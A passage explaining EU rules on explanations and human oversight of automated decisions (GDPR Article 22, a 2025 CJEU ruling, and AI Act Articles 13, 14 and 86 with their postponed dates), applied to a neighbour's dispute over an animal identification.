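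European law entitles people to some of this information. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to contest certain decisions made solely by automated means, and to have a human intervene. In one Austrian case, a phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in that case in February 2025 that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell them how different personal data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

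The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk:

- Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the outputs and use them properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks.
- Article 14 requires human oversight by people who understand the system's limits, are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and can overrule it.
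- Article 86 gives people who are significantly affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires anyone to trace a network's calculations, and most of the duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The 2024 Act put many medical classifiers in the second group. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, unless it is obvious.

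The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the listed uses, so it doesn't extend to a medical classifier merely because it is part of a regulated device. This right also depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027. Identifying animals isn't a listed use, and Article 22 of the GDPR concerns automated decisions about people, so the neighbour would probably have to challenge the agency under ordinary national law. The DNA test would help her more there than any explanation of the verdict.
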